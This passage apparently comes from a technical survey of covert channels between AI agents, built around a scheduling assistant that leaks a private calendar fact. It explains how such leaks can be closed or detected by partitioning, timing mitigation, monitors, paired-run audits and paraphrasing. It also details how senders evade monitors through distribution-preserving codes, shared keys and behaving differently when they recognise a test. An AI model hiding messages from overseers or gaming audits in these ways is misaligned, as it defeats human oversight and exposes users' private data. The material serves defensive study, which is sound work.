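The surest way to close a storage channel is to remove the shared state. If the assistant and the booking agent have separate folders, the assistant can no longer signal through file names, because that row of the matrix loses one of its letters. Where both agents need a resource, the operator can partition it by giving each a fixed share. With a limit of 100 requests per minute, each agent could have 50, and the booking agent would then learn only about its own use from a refusal.

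The shares must stay fixed for this to work. If the booking agent can borrow requests that the assistant is not using, the number it can borrow once again reveals what the assistant is doing. But fixed shares waste capacity. An assistant that needs 80 requests in a busy minute has to wait even if the other 50 go unused. Separate caches are also wasteful, because the system must compute some results twice. The waste is greatest with small shares and irregular workloads, which are common among agents.

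The task queue is harder to divide because the assistant uses it to give the booking agent work. The operator can hide the number of waiting tasks and remove them in a fixed order, but the booking agent must still receive them. The assistant can therefore still use any choice it has in how to write the tasks and when to send them as a channel.

### Random delay and rounding

A random delay makes arrival times less informative. If the assistant waits between zero and ten extra seconds, with every delay equally likely, replies arrive 3 to 13 seconds after the request in ordinary weeks and 5 to 15 seconds after it in interview weeks. The colleague learns nothing from a reply that takes between 5 and 13 seconds, but she can infer the reason from the 20% of replies that fall outside that range. If the two kinds of week are equally likely, she learns an average of 0.2 bits per reply.

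She can overcome much of this protection by repeating the question. If she asks ten times about the same Wednesday and the assistant draws a new delay each time, the chance that at least one reply reveals the reason is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Extending the maximum delay to 100 seconds cuts the leak per reply to 0.02 bits, but makes the assistant wait 50 seconds on average.

Rounding releases messages only at fixed clock ticks, such as every ten seconds. If both possible reply times fall between the same two ticks, the colleague sees no difference. But if requests arrive at random, a tick separates the two times in one case out of five, which again leaks 0.2 bits on average to a colleague who knows when she asked. She can also choose when to ask. If she asks four seconds before a tick, an ordinary reply arrives after four seconds and an interview reply after fourteen. Rounding then makes the difference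 easier to see by increasing it from two seconds to ten.

Metere measured how rounding sending times affects a channel in which the sender encodes bits in the gaps between messages. Rounding left roughly one-fifth of the channel open because some differences in the gaps survived. The fraction depends on his code and the spacing of the release times, so it would not carry over to other systems.

### Fixed and predicted release times

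The colleague could not exploit the ticks if the assistant always replied exactly ten seconds after her request. This closes the timing channel as long as every reply is ready by then. The fixed delay is a form of constant-time execution, which *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) describes as inefficient because the system must pad every fast computation to the length of the slowest. The system must also limit how much data it accepts or reveal an upper bound on the amount. For the assistant, this means choosing a maximum size for calendar entries. If an entry exceeds that size and no reply is ready after ten seconds, the timing channel becomes a termination channel.

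The same paper describes constant time as stricter than differential privacy requires. Differential privacy is weaker than probabilistic noninterference because it allows the probabilities of what an observer sees to change slightly when one person's data change. Probabilistic noninterference allows no change, so this reason for relaxing constant time does not apply to it.

Predictive mitigation is a compromise for systems whose slowest run is very long or unknown. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (2010), Askarov, Zhang and Myers put a mitigator between the system and the observer that delays outputs to limit how much information their timing reveals. They report that such mitigators can meet any chosen limit, but reduce performance. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time, so an observer who knows the schedule learns nothing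 from a correct prediction. If an output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

Suppose a mitigator starts by releasing each reply two seconds after the request and doubles the wait whenever a reply is late, up to 64 seconds. There are six possible waits, so the timing of a single reply can carry log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Without the mitigator, an observer who could measure every millisecond up to 64 seconds could get 16 bits from a reply. The reduction in leakage grows over repeated replies because the mitigator never returns to a shorter wait. Over 1,000 replies it can change the wait at most five times, which allows about 8.5 trillion sequences of waits, so the timing of all 1,000 replies can carry at most 43 bits in total.

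But one slow reply makes all later ones slow. In this example, a single run of 40 seconds would make the colleague wait 64 seconds for every reply from then on. The bound also doesn't protect a short secret. If an interview causes the first late reply, that one change of schedule reveals the interview.

### Constant-rate release

Constant-rate release sends messages at fixed intervals whatever the agent is doing. When Metere used it instead of rounding, his receiver did no better than chance, and he measured no remaining information in the gaps between messages. He used his own sender and receiver, as in his other tests, but theory also supports the result because the sender cannot control the gaps.

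The result depends on the sender always having a message ready. Metere's monitor keeps messages at least one interval apart, which makes the gaps uniform if the agent is sending quickly. But the agent can still lengthen a gap by sending nothing, and by choosing which intervals to leave empty, it can convey up to one bit per interval. Preventing this requires filling empty intervals with dummy messages. Metere's design includes them but leaves them off by default because they are intrusive.

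Sending at a constant rate adds delay and filler traffic. Suppose the assistant's connection carries one message every ten minutes. A reply that becomes ready at a random moment waits five minutes on average, or longer if others are ahead of it. The connection carries 144 messages a day, so if the assistant has six real ones, the other 138 are filler. Sending every minute would cut the average wait to 30 seconds but raise the number of filler messages to 1,434. All messages must also be the same size, or their lengths would reveal which were real. For streamed answers, McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets to a constant rate because they wanted users to get each token without delay.

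Filler works only against an observer who cannot recognise it. An eavesdropper on an encrypted connection sees 144 identical packets, but a colleague who opens her messages can tell a real invitation from a dummy one. Against such a colleague, the assistant could instead answer all requests at five o'clock every afternoon and reply to each, even if only to say that it has found no suitable time. She could then learn nothing about the Wednesday block from the arrival time, but she would wait up to a day for an answer that was ready in five seconds.

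## Detecting a leak from message statistics and from paired runs

No single message from the scheduling assistant can prove a leak, but a monitor can count how often each order, phrase and length occurs across many messages and compare the counts with those of an honest assistant. This comparison misses assistants that leak without changing these frequencies. To catch them, an auditor must either know which secret the assistant had when it wrote each message, or choose the secrets herself and run the assistant on them.

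### When a hidden message is undetectable

The best-informed monitor of this kind knows the message law of an honest sender and that of the sender under suspicion. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats its task as deciding which of the two distributions a message came from. He first presented this model in 1998. If P_C is the law of innocent messages and P_S the law of messages with hidden content, he measures how far apart they are by their relative entropy:

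D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ over m of P_C(m) log₂ [P_C(m) / P_S(m)]

A steganographic system is ε-secure if this number is at most ε. It is perfectly secure if the number is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. The monitor can then do no better than chance, even with unlimited computing power.

Suppose an honest assistant lists Tuesday first in 70% of its messages and a leaking one does so in 50%. The relative entropy between the two distributions is about 0.12 bits per message. If the assistant is equally likely to be honest or leaking, a monitor that sees one message should guess "honest" if Tuesday comes first and "leaking" otherwise, and it will be right 60% of the time. After 50 independent messages, it can be right about 93% of the time.

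*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) considers a monitor that can do only a feasible amount of computation. The monitor may collect any number of innocent messages and choose the text to be hidden, and must then distinguish the sender's output from innocent messages. The system is secure if every such monitor's advantage over guessing becomes negligible as the secret key shared by sender and receiver gets longer.

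They proved that secure systems exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes they do. The proof also requires ordinary communication to be random enough that every possible next piece has a probability below one half. Even if the honest assistant orders two slots by tossing a fair coin, each order has a probability of exactly one half, which just misses this condition. Two such messages taken together meet it, because each combination has a probability of one quarter.

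The sender must also be able to draw perfect samples of innocent communication. Hopper and colleagues call this requirement the weakest point of their constructions, because a person may be unable to write several independent versions of the same letter. A language model can easily produce many independent drafts, so an AI agent comes much closer to meeting the requirement.

Steganographic security and noninterference are different requirements. Suppose half of all weeks contain an interview and an honest assistant would toss a coin to decide whether to put Tuesday first. An assistant that puts Tuesday first exactly in interview weeks produces the same distribution of messages as the coin, so it is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, yet it reveals every interview to a colleague who knows the rule. An assistant that always puts Tuesday first is easy to distinguish from the coin but reveals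 nothing about the interviews.

### What a known message law leaves open

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, which describes a sender by the table Q(z | s), generalizes this point. Pandey and colleagues give a passive monitor the exact message law, so that sampling error cannot explain its failures, and work out which amounts of leakage are consistent with the monitor's information. If Q can be any table, every amount from zero up to a maximum, G, is consistent.

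The message distribution is an average over the rows of the table, and many tables have the same average. With interviews in half of all weeks, the coin assistant, the 90/10 assistant and the assistant that signals every interview all put Tuesday first half the time, but they leak 0, 0.53 and 1 bit per message respectively.

To find the maximum, one looks at all the joint distributions of secrets and messages that agree with the known frequencies of each. Mathematicians call these couplings. If secret and message are independent, the leakage is zero. The coupling with the least joint entropy gives the most leakage:

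G = H(S) + H(Z) − (the smallest possible joint entropy of S and Z)

Mixing these two couplings in different proportions gives every value in between. The range is a single value only if the secret is certain beforehand or the sender always sends the same message.

The maximum leak can be lower when some messages are more common than others. If Tuesday comes first in two thirds of messages and the chance of an interview is 50%, one message can leak at most 0.459 bits. Two messages about two independent weeks can leak more than twice as much, because the assistant can match pairs of messages to pairs of secrets more closely than it can match single messages to single secrets. The maximum for two messages is 1.394 bits if the assistant knows both weeks' secrets in advance, and 1.099 bits if it has to send the first message before learning the second secret.

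Watching the receiver adds no information if its behaviour depends only on the message. Watching a whole conversation can help. If a colleague asks about the same Wednesday ten times, an assistant that chooses the order by coin flip has only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same order every time. To escape notice, a leaking assistant must match an honest assistant's probability distribution over the entire sequence of messages, not just for each message separately.

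### Sixteen routes and one private bit

Pandey and colleagues test whether a monitor does better if it also knows what the message was supposed to convey. In their test, a sender reads reports of technical faults and tells a receiver which of 16 equally likely teams, or routes, should handle each one. Each report also contains a private bit that the receiver doesn't need, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the route.

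The message contains the route and one extra bit. An honest sender sets the extra bit by tossing a coin, while a leaking sender copies the private bit into it.

| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 32 possible messages | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Reports that reach the right team | 100% | 100% |
| Information about the whole private state | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit, given the route | 0 bits | 1 bit |

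A monitor that sees every message, every action of the receiver and the true route of every report still can't distinguish the two senders, because with either sender the extra bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whichever route is correct.

A monitor that knows the private bit can compare it with the extra bit. If they differ, the sender is honest, and if they match, the sender is more likely to be the leaking one. Starting from even odds, this monitor identifies the sender correctly 75% of the time after one message and 99.95% of the time after ten, while a monitor without the private bit stays at 50% even after a billion messages.

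Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that knows the joint distribution of routes and messages can determine the total leakage only if, for each route, either the rest of the private state or the message is always the same. Forcing one fixed message per route would therefore let the monitor determine the leakage, and the study tests an interface that does this.

How far this limit applies depends on who is monitoring. An operator who stores each calendar with the resulting message can already match secrets to messages. A company that inspects traffic leaving the user's device cannot, and would need to see the private records to do so.

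### The monitors in the routing experiment

In the example, the honest sender happens to include a random bit. Pandey and colleagues also ran the routing task with real text from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weights model. They wrote 64 invented reports, four for each route, which differed in administrative details such as the office that took the report. The model had to name the fault and its severity, add a short summary and leave out the administrative details. One private bit depended on those details.

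A leaking sender used the same model and instructions as the honest sender but let the private bit influence which of up to 16 ordinary drafts it sent. A program given the decoding method recovered the bit from the text in all 8,192 test rounds. The receiver picked the right route in 98.60% of rounds, compared with 98.90% with the honest sender, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

They then tested several monitors. The table gives each monitor's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen leaking message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The last column is for another leaking sender, which also kept the distribution of messages for each route almost unchanged.

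| Monitor | Sender that chooses among drafts | Sender that preserves the law |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at layout and length | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Looks at patterns of characters | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Measures how unlikely the text is for the model | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the selection rule, sees one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the selection rule, sees 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the true private bits and how to read them, sees 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

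The three generic monitors failed to detect the leaks because the honest model might have written any of the messages. The informed monitor succeeded against the first leaking sender because it could calculate which messages that sender would favour. With 16 messages and a fixed threshold, it flagged 36 of 64 leaking collections and one of 64 honest ones. One false alarm in 64 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 8%, so the monitor's practical value is uncertain.

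The informed monitor's success also depended on how strongly the honest model's messages depended on the private bit. A sender that favours some drafts when the bit is 0 and the others when it is 1 produces the usual overall mixture of messages if honest messages don't depend on the bit, but shifts the mixture if they do. Pandey and colleagues prove that in a balanced case the shift is proportional to the strength of this dependence. Halving the dependence roughly quadruples the number of messages a monitor needs.

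In the experiment, the dependence was considerable. At least one administrative detail appeared in 18.8% of honest messages, even though the instructions forbade it. The theory predicted, from the honest messages alone, that no monitor could score above 0.671 on a single message. The informed monitor came close, at 0.645. The leak would have been harder to detect if the model had stated administrative details less often in honest messages.

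Against the sender that preserves the message distribution, the informed monitor scored 0.540 on 16 messages, within the range expected by chance with 64 collections of each kind. The sender still revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. Pandey and colleagues added this sender after the main experiment, reusing drafts already collected.

The experiment covers one small model and one artificial task. The researchers' own software made the selection, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would leak this way by itself. The monitors that used the model's probabilities could also consult all 64 possible reports, an unusual advantage that makes the monitors' failures more informative than their successes.

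### Changing only the secret

An auditor with access to the assistant can create the missing pair of runs by running two copies that differ only in the reason for the Wednesday block. Computer scientists call this method self-composition.

The operator's stored calendars and messages are weaker evidence than paired runs. Users may schedule interviews in quiet weeks, when they have more free slots. The messages would then differ between interview weeks and other weeks even if the assistant ignored the reason. Paired runs rule out such explanations because only the secret changes between them.

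It can be hard to change only the secret, though. If the user's inbox contains an invitation to the interview, the auditor has to change that as well, or the assistant can still learn about the interview from it. She must also leave the permitted information unchanged. A replacement meeting that lasts an hour longer would change the free slots, which the assistant is allowed to respond to.

If the assistant makes random choices, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare how often each output appears. At temperature zero, the output usually stays the same across repeated runs, so she would instead vary the requests and calendars and check each pair of runs for a difference.

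If the assistant is random, she must be careful about pooling different requests. Suppose that in interview weeks the assistant usually lists Tuesday first for Anna and Thursday first for Ben, and does the opposite in other weeks. Averaged over both colleagues, Tuesday comes first half the time whether or not there is an interview, but each colleague's messages reveal the interview. Noninterference compares runs with the same public inputs, so the test must too.

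### How many runs it takes

Suppose the auditor looks only at which slot comes first. Let p₁ be the probability that Tuesday comes first with an interview and p₂ the probability without one. She wants to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of audits of a harmless assistant and to detect a leaking one in 80% of audits. Statisticians call these figures the significance level and the power. The usual approximation for the number of runs per secret value is:

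n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table gives the result for four assistants, with the leakage per message assuming a 50% chance of an interview. The first row uses an exact calculation because the approximation is unreliable for very small samples.

| Tuesday first with and without an interview | Runs per secret value | Leakage per message |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7 | 0.53 bits |
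| 60% and 40% | about 94 | 0.029 bits |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 | 0.007 bits |
| 51% and 49% | about 9,800 | 0.0003 bits |

The number of runs needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so a difference ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many runs. Similarly, a colleague who sees one message from the 51/49 assistant will guess the reason correctly 51% of the time, and she would need thousands of messages about the same Wednesday to become confident. So a leak too weak for a large audit to find is also of little use to an observer who sees few messages, provided the audit examined the right feature and secrets.

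A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove noninterference. If Tuesday comes first in 50 of 100 runs with an interview and in 50 of 100 without one, the true difference could still be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence. With 9,800 runs of each kind, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. No finite number of runs brings it to zero, so an auditor should report the largest difference consistent with the data.

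She will usually want to check more than the order of the slots. If she tests 20 independent features of a harmless assistant, such as length, greeting and response time, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of runs needed to detect a 60/40 difference from 94 to about 180 per secret value.

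Testing every possible feature of the wording is impractical. If a message has a million equally likely versions, an auditor who collects 1,000 runs will find fewer than one identical pair on average. Almost every version occurs once or never, so she can't compare their frequencies. She has to decide which features to count, or train a classifier to predict the secret from the text, and either method can miss a pattern that a receiver knows how to read. The monitor that scored perfectly in the routing experiment had both the true private bits and the rule for reading them.

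### Untested secrets and agents that recognise a test

A paired test covers only the secrets that the auditor tries. An assistant might treat interviews and ordinary meetings alike but respond differently to a medical appointment or the name of a particular employer. Ten possible reasons make 45 pairs to compare. Detecting a 60/40 difference in any given pair, with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, takes about 200 runs of each reason, or 2,000 in total.

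Rare triggers are harder to find. If only one calendar entry in a thousand affects the order of the slots, an auditor who tries 100 randomly chosen entries has a 90% chance of missing it. Random testing is therefore better at finding a common dependence, such as an accidental tie-break, than one designed to respond to a single fact. An auditor who can guess which facts an attacker would want should test those first.

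The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anwar and colleagues point to growing signs that language models can detect when they are being evaluated. Suppose an assistant has a 60/40 dependence in normal use but recognises 90% of the audit runs and orders the slots by coin toss in those. The split in the audit then shrinks to 51% against 49%, and the auditor needs about 9,800 runs per secret value instead of 94. If the assistant recognises every test, the audit can't detect the dependence with any number of runs.

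Building the tests from real sessions makes them harder for the assistant to recognise. The operator could copy a session just before the assistant reads the calendar, change the secret in the copy and prevent the copy from sending anything. This keeps the requests and calendars realistic, but the auditor has to handle real private data. An altered entry that doesn't fit the rest of the inbox could also reveal that the session is a test.

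### Receivers who hold a key

So far the observer has known at most the assistant's rule. A receiver may also share a key with the sender. A key is information that only they have and that affects how to read the message.

Suppose the assistant and one colleague share a key made of coin tosses, one for each message, and each toss determines which order stands for an interview. Observers without the key see Tuesday first half the time whether or not there is an interview, so the assistant satisfies probabilistic noninterference for them. But the colleague can tell from every message whether there is an interview.

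Pandey et al. prove that a sender of this type can leave the joint distribution of private states and messages unchanged, so even an auditor who knows the secret behind each message finds nothing. The mutual information I(S; Z) is the same as for an honest sender. I(S; Z, K), where K is the key, measures what the colleague can learn. In the coin example, I(S; Z) is zero and I(S; Z, K) is one bit.

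An auditor therefore has to state noninterference separately for a receiver who holds a key. If the key is independent of the secret, the requirement is:

For every message z, every key k and any two private states s and s′ with the same permitted information, Q(z | s, k) = Q(z | s′, k).

A paired test can check this if the auditor can hold the key fixed. She could restart the assistant from the same saved state, including the key, and change only the secret. The order would then switch when the reason did. If each run uses a new key, or the key depends on something she doesn't think to control, the difference averages out.

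She shouldn't fix all of the assistant's randomness and treat any difference as a leak. A language model that reads a different calendar entry may choose different words even with the same random seed. An observer who doesn't know the seed learns nothing from this, as long as each message has the same probability under both secrets.

Cryptography can make keyed messages still harder to find. Pandey and colleagues report that Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) constructed hidden conversations between AI agents that no feasible computation can tell from honest ones, under standard types of cryptographic assumptions. The conversations stay hidden even from a passive auditor who knows the agents' private contexts.

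### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues look for hidden content with their measure of usable information, the gain that a message gives an observer on a given task. They compare a receiver who may be able to decode such content with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is:

Gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

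Suppose the task is to guess whether the Wednesday block is an interview, when both answers are equally likely. A colleague who knows the 90/10 assistant's rule is right 50% of the time without the message and 90% with it, a gain of 40 percentage points. A sentinel who doesn't know the rule gains nothing, so the gap is 40 points. The normalised gap is this gap divided by the receiver's gain. Here it is 1, which means the sentinel can use none of what the receiver gets from the message.

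This comparison doesn't require a known distribution of innocent messages, which is useful because researchers haven't agreed on one for language models' normal reasoning. It can also detect hidden messages that are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, because a receiver who acts on the hidden content performs better even if the text looks ordinary. Better performance may also reveal that a receiver holds a key.

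The method requires that the auditor can intercept the message and show it to both agents, that she can observe their responses without letting them cause real harm, and that the hidden content affects their performance during the test. These conditions suit a model's written reasoning, but they fit the scheduling case less well if the receiver is a human colleague, who would have to agree to take the test.

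Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on models that used their own written reasoning, so the sender was also the receiver. In the simplest test, they enciphered a growing share of the words before showing the text to the sentinel. With a sentinel of equal ability, the normalised gap rose from 0 for plain text to 1 for fully enciphered text.

Another test used models trained to track a series of coin flips using code words. The normalised gap between a model with a large set of code words and a sentinel trained on none of them was 0.92. The gap fell to 0.29 when the sentinel was trained on half of the words. Giving an untrained sentinel more time to reason also reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

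These tests confirm that the measure responds to known codes. They are weaker evidence that it responds to codes a model develops by itself, because the researchers supplied the cipher or the code words in every test.

A model can violate noninterference even when the gap is zero. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a positive or negative tone depending on the applicant's nationality, without naming the nationality. A base model without this training predicted the loan decision from the summaries as accurately as the trained model (about 88%), so there was no positive gap. The tone still depended on nationality, which violates noninterference if nationality is the secret. The violation is arguably worse because any reader can benefit from it.

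The gap also depends on the task. In one experiment the cipher changed words but not numbers, so the sentinel could still solve arithmetic problems from the text and the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to find remarks about being evaluated, because those were in words. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, there can be a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them but produces one on some other task. Adding tasks to the list can only shrink the set of messages that escape detection.

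Anwar and colleagues prove a similar result about missing context. A hidden message may be useful only when combined with a fact that the receiver will learn later. If the auditor leaves that fact out of the test, she measures a gap of zero. A receiver might also do badly on purpose, but they argue that this is harder than in an ordinary test, because the receiver has to match the performance of a sentinel whose ability it may not know.

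A positive gap can be a false alarm if the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. In a test with loan summaries that hid the applicant's nationality in the style of their headings, the receiver was always right and the sentinel was right 48% of the time. The unfamiliar style had confused the sentinel. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%, which cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. Most of the original gap came from the hidden code, but about a third came from underestimating the sentinel's ability.

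Finally, the auditor needs to know the right answers to the task. If the task is to guess the reason for the Wednesday block, she must know the true reason behind each message in the test. She can measure the steganographic gap without knowing the distribution of innocent messages, but to measure the leakage of a particular secret she still needs to know the secret's value for each message, which the passive monitor did not know.

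## What paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

An operator who cannot tell whether the assistant's messages carry a secret can have a second language model reword all of them before they go out. The wartime censor who changed "dead" to "deceased" did the same by hand. Paraphrasing requires no evidence of a leak, so it also applies to messages that no monitor could have flagged. How well it protects the secret depends on whether the secret affects only the wording of the messages or also their meaning.

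### The ideal paraphraser

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) defines an ideal paraphraser as one that preserves a message's meaning in its context and never sees the secret. If two messages mean the same thing, the paraphraser is equally likely to produce any given rewrite from either.

Write S for the secret, Z for the assistant's message, M for its meaning and Z′ for the rewrite. Information about the secret can then reach the observer only along this chain:

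S → Z → M → Z′

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that no step in such a chain can add information about where it began. In terms of mutual information:

I(S; Z′) ≤ I(S; M) ≤ I(S; Z)

The first inequality comes from calculating in two ways how much M and Z′ together reveal about S. Starting from the meaning gives I(S; M) + I(S; Z′ | M). The second term is zero because, once the meaning is fixed, the rewrite depends only on the paraphraser's own random choices. Starting from the rewrite gives I(S; Z′) + I(S; M | Z′), whose second term cannot be negative. So I(S; Z′) cannot exceed I(S; M).

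The same calculation for the original message gives I(S; Z) = I(S; M) + I(S; Z | M). The last term is what the wording reveals beyond the meaning, and an ideal paraphraser removes all of it.

These formulas also hold when the request and the free slots are fixed. An auditor needs this version because the assistant may reveal the free slots. If a colleague shares a key with the assistant, the auditor must also hold the key fixed.

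### The condition for noninterference

Let q(m | s) be the probability that the assistant's message has meaning m when its private state is s, and R(z′ | m) the probability that the paraphraser turns that meaning into the text z′. With the public inputs fixed, the observer sees z′ with probability:

Q′(z′ | s) = Σ over m of q(m | s) R(z′ | m)

The secret affects this sum only through q. If q(m | s) = q(m | s′) for every meaning m and any two private states s and s′ with the same permitted information, the rewritten messages satisfy probabilistic noninterference, no matter how much the original wording leaked.

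The converse holds if a reader can recover the meaning from the rewrite, as a good paraphrase should allow, because any difference in q then changes what the observer sees. So the exact condition is that the meaning depends on the secret only as far as the permitted information allows.

Suppose the assistant writes "meet" in interview weeks and "get together" in others. If both kinds of week are equally likely, the choice of words reveals one bit, and an ideal paraphraser reduces that to zero. Suppose instead that the assistant offers only one slot, Tuesday in interview weeks and Thursday in others. The paraphraser has to keep the day, because changing it would change the offer, so the colleague still learns the whole secret.

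Whether paraphrasing removes a signal hidden in the order of two time slots depends on whether the order counts as meaning. "Tuesday or Thursday" and "Thursday or Tuesday" offer the same times, and if the operator treats them as equivalent, an ideal paraphraser removes the signal. But if colleagues assume the user prefers the first slot, the order is part of the meaning and the paraphraser must keep it. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which differences count as meaning. Paraphrasing also doesn't affect the assistant's choice of whether and when to send a message.

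### Semantic entropy

Motwani and colleagues treat a language model as working in two steps. Given an input x, it picks a fact to express from a distribution h(x), then picks words to express it. An ideal paraphraser decouples the final wording from the original. They prove that the capacity of the hidden channel is then at most H(h(x)), the semantic entropy, which is the uncertainty about which fact the model will express. If the assistant is equally likely to offer any of eight slots, the semantic entropy is three bits, however many ways there are to phrase the offer.

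The proof assumes that meaning and wording can be cleanly separated. Motwani and colleagues concede that text does not always determine its meaning, since "She has wings" may describe a bird or be a metaphor. They expect this ambiguity and imperfect encoding methods to keep real senders below the bound.

Semantic entropy is only an upper bound on what a sender could leak, so a positive value does not mean that anything leaks. An assistant that picks one of two slots by tossing a fair coin has a semantic entropy of one bit but reveals nothing about the interview. The actual leak is I(S; M) with the permitted information held fixed.

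An auditor who applies the bound to the assistant must leave the secret out of x and include only the request and the free slots. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday exactly when there is an interview. The entropy of the offer given the whole calendar is zero, because the calendar determines the offer, yet the colleague learns one bit.

A paraphraser could also change a message's meaning, but Motwani and colleagues argue that it would need detailed knowledge of the task to avoid doing harm. For example, an agent may order its steps according to outside events that the paraphraser cannot observe, so the paraphraser cannot tell a sensible order from a hidden signal. Changing the meaning also leaves the sender and receiver with different records of their conversation.

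### Two paraphrasers and six channels

Anwar and colleagues tested how much of a hidden signal real paraphrasing removes, using summaries of invented loan applications. In their data, lenders accepted every English applicant and rejected every Welsh one, while the applicants' finances predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. They trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B to signal nationality in its summaries in one of six ways, and to predict the decision from those summaries.

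An untrained copy of the same model then reworded 1,000 summaries for each channel. Its milder prompt was to keep all details and standardise the style, and its stronger prompt was to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the content. The decoder was 100% accurate on the original summaries, and the table shows its accuracy after rewording.

| What varies with nationality | Kind of channel | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
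|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation of headings | Formatting | 100% | 61% |
| Style of list | Formatting | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words for work | Wording | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | Meaning | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% |

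The last two rows agree with the theory, since a paraphraser that keeps the meaning also keeps a signal encoded in the meaning. The first four rows show that the milder paraphraser was far from ideal, since it eliminated only one of four simple signals that had nothing to do with meaning.

Under the stronger prompt, the 74% accuracy for list style does not prove that the style survived, because a reader who looked only at the applicant's finances could score about 70%. Accuracy for word choice was 38%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so the decoder's output still depended on something in the text, and the signal may not have been removed. The paraphraser may have tended to swap the two words, in which case a decoder that accounted for the swap could recover part of the signal.

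The stronger paraphraser also damaged the content. Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 originals per channel with their rewrites, and it judged that the stronger prompt had degraded 16% of them overall, against about 3% for the milder one. Serious errors included changing annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly ones and 12 years to "a decade and a half". The judge was the same base model that had done the rewriting, so it may have missed some errors.

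A further test used 2,000 summaries without any hidden signal to measure how rewording affects decisions. After strong rewording, a separate model's accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But it recognised 59% of the applications that should fail, down from 67%, because vaguer wording had removed details such as high expenses.

The researchers planted these signals by training on explicit examples. They caution that signals a model develops by itself may be noisier and easier to disrupt.

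### Rewording as a test

Rewording can also help an auditor look for hidden content. Denamganaï simulated a market in which one seller used the first letter of its messages to tell a partner whether to keep or lower its price. He replayed the partner's decisions with the message reworded, then did the same with an outsider in the partner's position. With the code alone, rewording changed the partner's behaviour by 0.59 more than the outsider's, on a scale where 1 means the partner always acted differently and the outsider never did. Without the code, the difference was close to zero.

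Like the paraphraser, this test misses hidden signals carried by a message's meaning. Denamganaï shows that if both listeners respond only to the meaning, an ideal paraphrase produces no difference between them, whatever they have secretly agreed.

According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic has used paraphrasing to check whether training taught a model to hide reasoning in its written working. Its researchers trained one copy of an earlier version of the model on the original working and another on a paraphrase, then compared how well they performed. If the copies perform equally well, the model may have hidden nothing, or the hidden content may have survived paraphrasing. If the copy trained on the paraphrase performs worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, or it may just have damaged the reasoning.

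### Three bits per kilobyte

Much of the case for paraphrasing as a defence comes from Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023). They hid random bits in answers to general instructions and maths questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the answers, and measured how often a decoder could still recover the whole message. Their six encoding schemes ranged from adapted watermarks to choosing among preset introductions. Rewording almost always cut the hidden content to less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

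This result applies only under certain conditions. The paraphraser was usually weaker than the model that wrote the answers, so that it would be unable to read and preserve the hidden content. Roger and Greenblatt also assumed that the operator would penalise strange-looking answers, and they excluded schemes that attack the paraphraser, reasoning that its developers could later train it to resist them. Their estimate counted the whole message as lost if there was any decoding error, which understates how much information gets through when only part of a message is decoded correctly. Two other estimates gave similar results.

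Rewording had little effect on the quality of the maths answers but reduced the quality of the general ones by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt also wrote that a paraphraser may be unable to determine whether two function calls in a program can be safely swapped, or to replace an unusual example with an equally good one. They suggested penalising an answer that uses an unusual example where a standard one would do.

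Later tests suggest that senders can adapt to paraphrasing. Denamganaï cites work by Mathew and colleagues (2025) in which strategies optimised against paraphrasers still delivered one bit correctly more than 90% of the time on maths questions. If both values of the bit are equally likely, each answer reveals at least as much as a message from the 90/10 assistant.

Dineen and colleagues had a separate agent reword the updates that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents sent each other. The rewording agent saw only the public report and the message. Its rewording disrupted channels that pairs had already formed, but when it reworded every update from the first exchange onward, all three pairs tested still learned to communicate the secret, presumably because feedback led them to signals that survived rewording. Three pairs are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that testing a paraphraser against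 a fixed code can overstate how well it protects against agents that learn.

### How real paraphrasers fall short

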